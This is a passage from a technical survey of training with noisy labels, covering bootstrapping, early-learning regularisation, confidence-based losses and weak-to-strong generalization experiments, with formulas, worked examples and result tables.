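The hard loss replaces pₖ inside the brackets with 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. If the top class has probability p and a contradicting label has probability q, training closes the gap between their logits at a rate of 1 − 2s + (p − q). This rate is positive for s below one half, so a wrong label eventually becomes the top class, and from then on the target puts all its weight on it.

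Reed and colleagues found that s = 0.05 worked best for soft bootstrapping on MNIST and s = 0.2 for hard bootstrapping. In soft bootstrapping, s = 0.05 gives entropy a weight of 0.053. With two classes, that weight must be at least 3.6 to cancel the pull of a contradicting label, so s = 0.05 offers almost no protection against an isolated wrong label.

Their results fit this calculation. On MNIST, soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than the baseline overall, while hard bootstrapping was clearly better. On a set of faces labelled with emotions, accuracy was 85.3% with the baseline, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping. In both experiments, they started from a network already trained with cross-entropy.

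The largest gain came in a test on detecting people in photographs, where annotators had left many people unmarked and the training data counted each of them as background. Average precision, a summary of how many people a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, was 30.9% for the baseline, 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and 44.6% with hard bootstrapping.

*L2B* (2022) criticises bootstrapping for giving the network's prediction the same hand-picked share of every example's training target, which doesn't prevent the network from fitting noisy labels. A share that suits a mislabelled example is too large for a correctly labelled one that the network still gets wrong.

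### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularisation to stop mislabelled examples from dominating the gradient later in training. The method adds a term to the loss and leaves the labels unchanged.

The method first computes a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. At every epoch, the new average is m times the old one plus (1 − m) times the current prediction. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, m was 0.7. The average starts at zero, which gives the method a short built-in warm-up. With m = 0.7, if the network makes the same prediction in each of the first five epochs, the average reaches 83% of that prediction.

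The loss for an image with given label y is then

−ln pᵧ + λ ln(1 − S), with S = Σ pₖtₖ

where tₖ is the running average for class k. S is close to 1 only if the current prediction and the average both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then strongly negative, so the loss rewards confident predictions that agree with earlier ones.

The added term contributes λpₖ(S − tₖ)/(1 − S) to the gradient for the logit of class k. This contribution is negative if the class's running average tₖ is greater than S, and it then pushes the logit up during training. The table gives the values for a cat mislabelled "horse", with λ = 3 and a running average equal to the current prediction.

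| Class | Prediction and average | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of added term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| horse | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.62 | −0.33 |

With the added term, the cat and horse logits rise by almost the same amount, so the gap between the true class and the wrong label no longer shrinks.

For a correctly labelled cat with the same prediction, the gradient on the cat logit is −0.10 with cross-entropy alone and −1.34 with the added term. Clean examples therefore keep influencing the network after it has fitted them.

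### What the running average adds

When the running average equals the current prediction, early-learning regularisation closely resembles the confidence regulariser. With two classes, its added term widens the gap between the logits at a rate of λ(2p − 1), the same rate as the confidence regulariser with β = λ. The methods differ once the prediction moves away from its running average.

Suppose a network first gives a mislabelled image a probability of 0.97 for the true class and 0.01 for the wrong label. Its prediction then drifts to 0.50 and 0.45, perhaps because of updates for other images. The table shows how fast the gap between the two closes in each case, assuming ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly. A negative number means the gap widens again.

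| Method | Rate at 0.97 and 0.01 | Rate after drifting to 0.50 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.96 | 1.05 |
| Soft bootstrapping, s = 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Hard bootstrapping, s = 0.2 | 1.56 | 0.65 |
| Confidence regulariser, β = 2 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Early-learning term, λ = 3, average equal to current prediction | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Early-learning term, λ = 3, average still at 0.97 and 0.01 | 0.06 | −1.63 |

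A reward for confidence protects a prediction only while that prediction is confident, whereas the running average can also restore one that has become uncertain. However, with m = 0.7 the old prediction makes up only 12% of the average after six epochs, so the network has to recover quickly.

Liu and colleagues tested the term without averaging, using the current prediction as the target. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell to 38%, probably because the term then acts at full strength from the first epoch, when many predictions are wrong, and keeps the model from correcting them. Negative label smoothing collapsed similarly without a warm-up.

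When Liu's team computed the averages but trained with plain cross-entropy, the averages eventually fitted the noisy labels too. They also tried penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and average, which amounts to bootstrapping with averaged predictions. A larger weight on this penalty delayed memorisation but didn't prevent it, and the network began to overfit its initial predictions, including the wrong ones.

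The divergence penalty fails partly because it pulls predictions back to the average. Suppose the model gives a correctly labelled cat a "cat" probability of 0.99, and the average for that class is 0.9. The penalty lowers the cat logit because 0.99 is above 0.9. The early-learning term raises the logit because "cat" has the highest average. This keeps the clean example's gradient from vanishing.

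### How much of the gain confidence explains

Wei and colleagues compared these methods on noisy labels, reporting each one's best test accuracy. All columns in the table are for symmetric noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.45% | 82.72% | 74.04% | 38.27% |
| Bootstrapping | 86.06% | 81.65% | 75.26% | 35.81% |
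| Peer loss | 90.21% | 86.40% | 79.64% | 53.72% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 92.57% | 91.32% | 88.86% | 60.49% |

On CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, bootstrapping gained 1.2 points over cross-entropy and early-learning regularisation gained 14.8. In the other six settings Wei's team tried, including two with asymmetric noise, bootstrapping did worse than cross-entropy.

Bootstrapping rewards confidence too weakly for these results to show that rewarding it is useless. Peer loss is a better comparison, since it rewards confidence more strongly and has no memory of earlier predictions. It gained 5.6 points at 60% noise, a little over a third of the gain from early-learning regularisation. That is a rough guide to what confidence can explain, but the comparison didn't measure confidence or hold it equal across methods.

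Part of the 14.8 points probably comes from the training schedule. In Liu's experiments at the same noise rate, early-learning regularisation reached 86.12% with the standard schedule. With a schedule that repeatedly lowers and resets the learning rate, it reached 88.87%, almost identical to Wei's figure. Liu's cross-entropy baseline, trained without those resets, reached 74.14%, so the gain from the method itself is closer to 12 points.

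In *Confidence Adaptive Regularization for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Lu, Bo and He (2021) tried this kind of schedule with plain cross-entropy at 40% label noise. The schedule slowed memorisation but did not prevent it.

Results on asymmetric noise are further evidence that memory plays a role. For this noise, Liu's team used λ = 1 with a longer memory of m = 0.9. With two classes and no memory, a contradicting label would have a constant pull of 1 at λ = 1, as it does in peer loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise still rose from 80.1% to 90.1%.

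On Clothing1M, with real labelling errors, the gain was smaller: 72.9% for early-learning regularisation against 69.1% for cross-entropy.

### Letting trust in the model grow

Bootstrapping with a fixed share gives the network's predictions the same weight in the first epoch, when they are almost random, as in the last. A progressive rule instead computes the share s for each example as the product of two factors. The first rises along an S-shaped curve from about 0 at the start of training to about 1 at the end. The second is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's entropy to its maximum possible value, so it is high for confident predictions.

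Suppose there are ten classes and the time factor has reached 0.92. A prediction that gives 0.97 to the true class and 0.01 to a wrong given label has a confidence factor of about 0.92, so s is about 0.84. The target then gives the true class 0.82 and the wrong label 0.17, which effectively corrects the label. If the top probability is only 0.5 and the rest is spread nearly evenly, s is about 0.2 and the given label still gets most of the weight.

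Noisy labels complicate this rule because they lower the model's confidence before memorisation begins. Uncertain predictions keep s small, and mixing them into the target makes the target uncertain too. The rule therefore first sharpens predictions with a temperature below one. At a temperature of 0.5, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.91, 0.07, 0.02).

Sharpening also causes most of the push towards confident predictions. If the target used the unsharpened prediction, treated as a constant, the rule would only multiply each example's gradient by 1 − s. In the confident case above, the wrong label's pull would fall from 1.96 to about 0.3, but a correct label's pull would shrink by the same proportion.

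The rule has to give weight to the model's predictions before the model starts memorising wrong labels. In the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, memorisation began around epoch 10 to 12 of 200, when a time factor centred on the halfway point would still have been close to zero. By the time it rose, the network would have been confident in the wrong labels, and the rule would have reinforced them. A rule with this time factor therefore suits training schedules in which memorisation starts late.

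### Keeping, dropping or correcting labels

Other methods use confidence to decide how to treat each label. In the method of Lu and colleagues, an extra output of the network produces a confidence value c between 0 and 1 for every image. If the given label has probability q, the loss is

−ln(1 − c(1 − q)) − λ ln c

At c = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lowering c reduces the loss on a label to which the network assigns low probability, but the second term adds a penalty for lowering it. The network therefore tends to give mislabelled images low values of c.

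A low c also weakens the label's gradient. If the network could choose the best c for each image, then at λ = 1 the gradient would be multiplied by q/(1 − q) when q is below one half and would otherwise be unchanged. A wrong label with q = 0.01 would lose 99% of its gradient. With a uniform prediction over ten classes, every label would keep only 11% of its gradient, so learning would start slowly, as it does with generalised cross-entropy.

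Lu's team keeps the given labels until epoch 60. After that, an image's target moves gradually towards the network's predictions, but only if its confidence value exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-100, clean and mislabelled images had similar confidence values, so the researchers needed another loss term to separate them.

*Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Burgert, Henkel and Demir, 2026) describes a method for satellite images, which can show several kinds of land at once. If an image's label marks "forest" as absent, the method keeps that entry when the network gives forest a low probability, ignores it when the probability is moderately high, and changes it to "present" when the probability is very high.

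The method combines this rule with a version of early-learning regularisation. It improved robustness most when annotators had left out classes that were present, or had both left out some classes and added others that were absent. Burgert and colleagues also found that flipping rules designed for images with a single label can't be applied directly to images with several, because missing and superfluous labels affect training differently.

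Replacing a label with the model's prediction is riskier than dropping the label. It improves the training data only if the prediction is right more often than the label when the two disagree. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a network is right on 90% of images and the labels are right on 95%, replacing every label that differs from the network's prediction makes the data worse.

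In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the labels unchanged. They compute a margin for each example, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other class. For the cat picture, the margin is 0.42 with the label "cat" and −0.575 with the label "horse". In each batch, they set a threshold so that a chosen share of examples falls below it, and add a loss term that increases the margins of the examples above it.

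This term raises confidence mostly in labels that already match the network's predictions. A smooth weight replaces the sharp cut-off, so examples just below the threshold still count a little. On CIFAR-100, clean labels mostly had positive margins and wrong labels mostly had negative ones, whether the errors were human or artificial.

Shi and colleagues added the term to five existing methods on six benchmarks, and accuracy rose by up to 3.39%. The term did not reduce accuracy when all the labels were correct. The gains are small compared with those of early-learning regularisation under heavy noise, but the term needs no second network, clean data or estimate of the noise.

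### When early mistakes reinforce themselves

A network that trains on its own predictions can become more certain of its mistakes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias and studies it with pseudo-labels, the labels a network assigns to unlabelled images. In the next round of training, the network fits the wrong pseudo-labels and becomes harder to correct.

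Early-learning regularisation has the same weakness. With two classes, λ = 3 and a running average equal to the current prediction, training lowers the probability of a label that contradicts the model's prediction whenever the top class has a probability above 0.75, even if the label is correct.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias, measured by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, was more severe with fewer labelled images. Adding pseudo-labels from another source helped more early in training, because most wrong pseudo-labels arise then.

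Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias with mixup. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and the rest unlabelled, mixup cut the error rate from 11.40% to 7.16%. On CIFAR-100, also with 4,000 labels, it cut the error from 48.54% to 41.80%.

Even with mixup, the error was still 32.10% when only 500 CIFAR-10 images were labelled. With so few labels, a random batch of 100 images contains about one trusted label, so pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Arazo et al. therefore also set a minimum number of labelled images per batch.

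Arazo's team chose mixup because it lowers confidence, but their loss also includes an entropy term that pushes each pseudo-label towards a single class. A self-training method can thus need to encourage confidence so that its targets are clear, while limiting it enough that its mistakes remain correctable.

Liu's team measured the effect of adding three remedies to early-learning regularisation. With weight averaging, the predictions in the running average come from a smoothed copy of the network. With two networks, each gets its targets from the other, so neither directly reinforces its own mistakes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise.

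| Added to early-learning regularisation | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.83% | 72.54% |
| Second network | 91.86% | 73.49% |
| Weight averaging | 92.09% | 76.50% |
| Mixup | 91.05% | 81.43% |
| All three | 93.68% | 88.62% |

The remedies help most at 80% noise, where early predictions are least reliable. Mixup alone added nine points there, and all three remedies together added sixteen. The second network added little by itself, perhaps because two networks trained on the same noisy labels make many of the same mistakes.

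### Collapse onto one class

Entropy minimisation also has a trivial solution, because a network that predicts "cat" with certainty for every image makes predictions with zero entropy. Cross-entropy on the labels normally prevents this, but the protection weakens if only a few images have labels, or if the network's predictions replace most of each label.

Arazo and colleagues prevent collapse with a term that compares the network's average prediction with the expected share of each class. If there are K equally common classes and the average predicted probability of class k is hₖ, the term is

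Σ (1/K) ln((1/K)/hₖ)

The term is zero if the average prediction is uniform. If ten classes are equally common but the network gives one of them an average probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the term is 1.85. The term can be zero even when every prediction is fully confident, as long as the predictions are spread evenly across the classes.

Setting the term correctly requires knowing the true share of each class. If 80% of the images show cats but the term is set for equal shares, it pushes some correct "cat" predictions towards other classes. The term also misses errors that leave the shares unchanged. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a network that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat still has a balanced average prediction, so only correct labels can reveal the mistake.

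### Language models that train on their own answers

A language model can learn from its own confidence without labels. In one method, the model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, and training rewards those that end in its most frequent answer. Other methods reward low entropy or high probability directly. All of them make the model's answers more consistent.

Training a model on its own predictions can raise its accuracy without giving it new information. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 of 100 problems. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is then 44%. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer, its accuracy rises to 60%.

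A majority vote over many attempts would have scored 60% before training, so in this example the model has only learned to give the majority answer in one attempt. On the 40 harder problems, the chance of a right answer falls from 20% to zero. Further sampling can no longer find those answers, and a later round of training with real rewards would have no correct answers to reward.

Longer training can lead to the same kind of collapse as in image classification. A model that answers "0" to every problem is perfectly consistent, so it receives the full reward. The balance term that Arazo's team used is hard to apply here because nobody knows in advance how often each answer should occur. Developers also can't use the reward to detect the collapse, since it rises as accuracy falls. They can instead measure accuracy on a small set of problems whose answers they know, and stop training when it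 begins to drop.

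## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

Rewarding a strong model for confident predictions can help it learn from a weaker model's labels without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In the best-known test, a strong model trained on weak labels closed about 25% of the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Adding a confidence term to the training loss raised this to nearly 80%. Later tests on smaller models found much less benefit, and the method can help only where the strong model's own answers are better than the weak model's.

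### Supervising a more capable model

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Reviewers could not, for example, reliably check a million lines of complicated code from a model that programs better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

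They fine-tuned the small model on half of a dataset with true labels. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on its labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the true labels. Its accuracy is called the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

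Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 if it is as accurate as it would be with true labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 0.5. PGR is unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling model have similar accuracy. If they are 2 points apart, an error of 1 point in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

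The student can surpass its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. A large model may already be able to tell whether a film review is favourable, and need the labels only to show that this is the task. Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students trained with plain cross-entropy almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It was only about 10% for reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

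### Errors that a student can learn as a rule

A weak supervisor's errors are instance-dependent and systematic. Suppose a small model classifies film reviews by their positive words and so labels most sarcastic reviews "favourable". A student can learn this rule and apply it to new reviews, repeating the supervisor's errors without having memorised any particular example.

This violates the condition Cheng and colleagues set for their confidence regulariser, that the true class be the most likely label for every input. Most sarcastic reviews have the wrong label, so averaging over similar reviews reinforces the error. More data doesn't help either, because with unlimited data a student that fits the weak labels perfectly becomes a copy of its supervisor, and PGR is zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result in its own statistical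 framework, where training on weak labels doesn't give a consistent estimate of the target, so the error needn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

Burns and colleagues trained for a single epoch in the reward-modelling task. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended. The student had seen each example at most once, so the drop wasn't memorisation in the usual sense. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points.

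They also compared learnable errors with random ones, using questions from the science quiz SciQ. They trained linear classifiers on one model's internal representation of each question. The supervisors could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them and could therefore copy any supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random, with the same number of errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

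With fine-tuned language models too, PGR at a fixed error rate varied widely depending on which labels were wrong. When the errors were all on the longest examples, the student learned them faster than it learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

More encouragingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. A small model's errors may be hard for a large model to reproduce from limited data. Human errors may be easier to reproduce, since language models learn from human writing.

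### The auxiliary confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues mixed the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. Their tasks have two classes. Let *w* be the probability that the supervisor gives class 1, and *p* the student's probability for it. The student's hardened answer *h* is 1 if *p* is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary confidence loss is

(1 − α) CE(*w*, *p*) + α CE(*h*, *p*)

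where CE(*a*, *p*) = −*a* ln *p* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *p*) is the cross-entropy for a target *a*. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the whole loss equals ordinary cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)*w* + α*h*. This is hard bootstrapping with soft labels and a moving threshold.

Suppose the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.2, but the student is above the threshold, so *h* = 1.

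| α | Target for class 1 | Answer that the target favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | supervisor's |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | supervisor's |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | student's |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | student's |

The student keeps its answer only if α is above 0.375. Below that, the target still gives more weight to the supervisor's class, so the student switches to that class, and the confidence term only makes it less certain.

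Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In this example, α passes 0.375 after 10% of training for the largest students and 15% for the rest. Until then, training moves the student toward the supervisor's label, and the student learns what the task is. After that, training preserves the student's own answers.

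The loss limits how confident the student becomes when the two models disagree. If the target is 0.8, the loss pulls a student's confidence of 0.97 back towards 0.8. The confidence regulariser has no such limit. The loss also gives the student's answer more weight than the label, unlike the hard bootstrapping of Reed and colleagues, in which training eventually moves the model to a label that contradicts its answer. At α = 0.75, the target for the student's answer is 0.75 even when the label gives that answer a probability of 0.

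The threshold *t* is the median prediction in the batch, so half of the examples always have *h* = 1. This prevents the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example, but it can also produce a target that contradicts both models. Suppose the median is 0.8, and for one example the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor gives it 0.6. Both favour class 1, but the student's prediction is below the threshold, so *h* = 0 and the target at α = 0.75 is 0.15.

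Some of these errors are unavoidable. In a batch of 32 from two equally common classes, the number of class 1 examples differs from 16 by about two on average, so even a student that ranks every example correctly gets about two values of *h* wrong. If 80% of the examples belonged to class 1, it would get about ten wrong. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their language tasks and note that the threshold needs adjusting when classes are unbalanced. The median threshold made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but a large difference for a few.

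### Results on 22 language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the datasets, the student recovered nearly all of the gap. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy.

The difference between large and small students makes sense. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so keeping the student's answer in every disagreement beats adopting the supervisor's only if the student is more accurate. If the supervisor is right on 70% of examples, keeping the student's answers gains 15 points over copying the supervisor when the student is right on 85%, but loses 2 points when the student is right on 68%. The student also has to become more accurate than the supervisor by the end of the warm-up, before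 α is large enough to protect its answers.

Two measurements support the idea that the loss reduces copying. Students trained with it agreed less often with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. They also overfitted less. Burns and colleagues found that, for large gaps between the models, stopping training at the best true accuracy instead of the best agreement with the weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with plain cross-entropy, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Stopping at the best true accuracy requires true labels, so the gain only measures how much accuracy was lost to overfitting.

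The tasks may have been unusually favourable. On seven of them, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. The models could evidently do many of these tasks already, perhaps because similar questions appear in their pretraining text. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting with five weakly labelled examples.

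### Other confidence terms did less well

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence without the hardened answer. They added the prediction's entropy to the loss, or subtracted (*p* − 0.5)². Both terms helped in early tests that trained only a linear classifier on a frozen model, but they generally did worse than the auxiliary loss when the whole model was fine-tuned. Confidence terms also gave negative results when the classes were very unequal or when the researchers left out the balancing step.

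Part of the reason may be that the push from entropy minimisation weakens as the student becomes very confident. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.2 and the student gives 0.8, the entropy term needs a weight of 2.7 to cancel the label's pull. If the student gives 0.97, the term needs a weight of 7.6. The hardened answer instead provides a definite target of 0 or 1.

Methods designed for random label noise didn't transfer well. Generalised cross-entropy, which gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability, didn't improve on cross-entropy. Once a student has learned the supervisor's rule, it no longer assigns low probability to the wrong labels. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, brought no significant gain either. Adding random errors to the weak labels made them harder to copy, especially early in training,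 but didn't raise final accuracy.

Training on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. None of the methods worked in every setting. For chess, the best method was a chain of students of increasing size, each trained on the labels of the one before. For reward modelling, it was extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations.

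### Does lower entropy favour the student?

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give a theoretical reason for rewarding confidence. Let *g* be the true label, *w* the supervisor's prediction and *s* the student's, each a list of class probabilities. They prove that

CE(*g*, *s*) ≤ CE(*g*, *w*) − R(*s*, *w*) + H(*s*) + ε

where every term is an average over inputs and training runs. H(*s*) is the entropy of the student's prediction, and R(*s*, *w*) = −Σ *s*ₖ ln *w*ₖ is the reverse cross-entropy, in which the two models have swapped places. The left side is the student's loss on true labels. Lower student entropy makes the right side smaller, so Xu and colleagues conclude that confident predictions help the student outperform its supervisor. They cite the auxiliary confidence loss as a method that fits this result.

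The conclusion holds only if the other terms stay the same, and they usually don't. Suppose the supervisor gives its top class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Three students then have the following averages:

| Student | Entropy | Loss on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor's 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the supervisor's top class 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Gives the true class 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

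The second and third students have the same entropy, but one does much worse than its supervisor and the other much better. The inequality still holds for the second student because ε is then at least 0.61. Lower entropy is good only when the student has information that the supervisor lacks.

Suppose the weak supervisor were trained many times on different samples. The remainder ε is zero if the student's prediction equals the geometric average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary from one supervisor to another, but not mistakes they all make. The result therefore covers the random part of a supervisor's error better than the systematic part.

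Xu and colleagues prove that larger students approach such an average, but the proof covers only squared error and a simple linear model with more features than examples. In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models, students trained on the combined labels of several supervisors had lower test loss than students with one supervisor, mainly because their variance was lower. Variance was still a much smaller part of the loss than bias, the error that remains after averaging over training runs. Larger students had lower bias.

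### Reverse KL divergence

Cross-entropy on soft labels trains the student to minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *w*ₖ ln(*w*ₖ/*s*ₖ), where *w*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the probabilities that the weak supervisor and the student give to class *k*. Reverse KL divergence swaps the two, giving Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*w*ₖ). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reverse form suits weak supervisors better. The forward form heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to a class the supervisor treats as possible. The reverse form lets the student concentrate its probability on the supervisor's most likely classes and disregard the rest, where a weak model's probabilities are least reliable.

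They prove that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If the reverse KL divergence between them is 0.1 after training, the student's divergence from the truth is at least 0.1 lower than the supervisor's. The proof assumes that only the last layer changes, that this layer can represent the true labels exactly, and that the set of possible students is convex, meaning any average of two students is also a possible student. Xu and colleagues point out that softmax usually violates the convexity assumption in classification.

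The guaranteed gain is also zero for a student that can copy its supervisor, because both forms of the divergence are smallest when the two models agree completely. Without limits on the student, reverse KL doesn't produce confident predictions either. It equals the reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy, and the entropy term favours spreading probability out. Reverse cross-entropy alone does push the student towards full confidence, but in the supervisor's top class.

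Reverse losses may help by slowing the student down. The table shows how fast each loss closes the gap between the student's two logits when the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.2 and the student prefers class 1. A negative number means the gap widens.

| Student's probability for class 1 | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
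| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Both reverse losses change a very confident student only slowly, much as mean absolute error does. But they always move it towards the supervisor's answer, and with enough training it ends up giving that answer. With the confidence loss, the student instead settles at a probability of 0.8 for its own answer.

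Yao and colleagues trained each student for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels, with three runs per setting. The tasks were to judge which of two chatbot answers was more harmless or more helpful. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Adding the auxiliary confidence loss modestly improved results further on the harmlessness task. They warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and any bias in the supervisor's predictions.

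In experiments on artificial data, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the student's improvement was close in size to its disagreement with the supervisor under forward KL as well as reverse KL.

### Replications with open models

In *weak to strong*, the research group EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with openly available models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of them, and all the models were nearly perfect on the other four. The confidence loss with α = 0.5 did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21.

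Chance alone would produce 16 or more wins out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that the losses were relatively large. EleutherAI calls the evidence for a benefit weak. It also notes that OpenAI's own results show little effect for models of about this size, so the replication neither contradicts nor confirms the large gain for GPT-4. Using an entropy penalty instead of the hardened answer was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.

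Xu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with other losses on harmlessness and helpfulness judgements. The table shows the test accuracy for each loss, averaged over six pairs of models. The largest model was Qwen-14B.

| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
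| Reverse for uncertain labels, ordinary for the rest | 95.54% | 68.38% |
| Weighted sum of ordinary and reverse | 95.31% | 68.65% |

The confidence loss did worse than cross-entropy for five of the six pairs on harmlessness, but better for all six on helpfulness, by 0.04 to 1.7 points. Students were already about 95% accurate on harmlessness, which left few wrong labels to counteract. Reverse cross-entropy showed the same pattern, so its advantage in the experiments of Yao and colleagues may not extend to other models. Encouraging confidence is one of several ways to get small gains here, and no later test has reproduced anything like the jump from 25% to 80%.

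Researchers have also modified the confidence loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists an adaptive version that adjusts the balance between the two targets during training and a Bayesian version for several supervisors.

### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach leaves the loss unchanged and removes the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct, using the weak model's internal activations at the last word it generates. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores answers on a different dataset that has none. The strong student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

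The table compares this with choosing labels at random or by the supervisor's own confidence. All methods used the same number of examples. The supervisor was the smallest model in the student's family for general knowledge and chess, and Qwen3-1.7B for maths.

| Task and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Most confident | Most trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
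| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Trust scores outperformed the supervisor's average log-probability, the usual measure of its confidence, in 19 of the 20 pairings across the three tasks. A supervisor can be confident and wrong, and its activations apparently contain information about these errors that its output probabilities don't. In chess, the smallest Qwen model solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but about 95% of its moves with the highest trust scores were correct.

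In chess, Qwen3-14B did better than it did when trained on true labels, partly because the training examples differed. The trust scores favoured easier puzzles, and some moves that the dataset marks as wrong were stronger than the official answer. Replacing those moves with the official ones lowered accuracy only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the advantage for large students, since random puzzles of matching difficulty gave Qwen3-14B only 35.9%.

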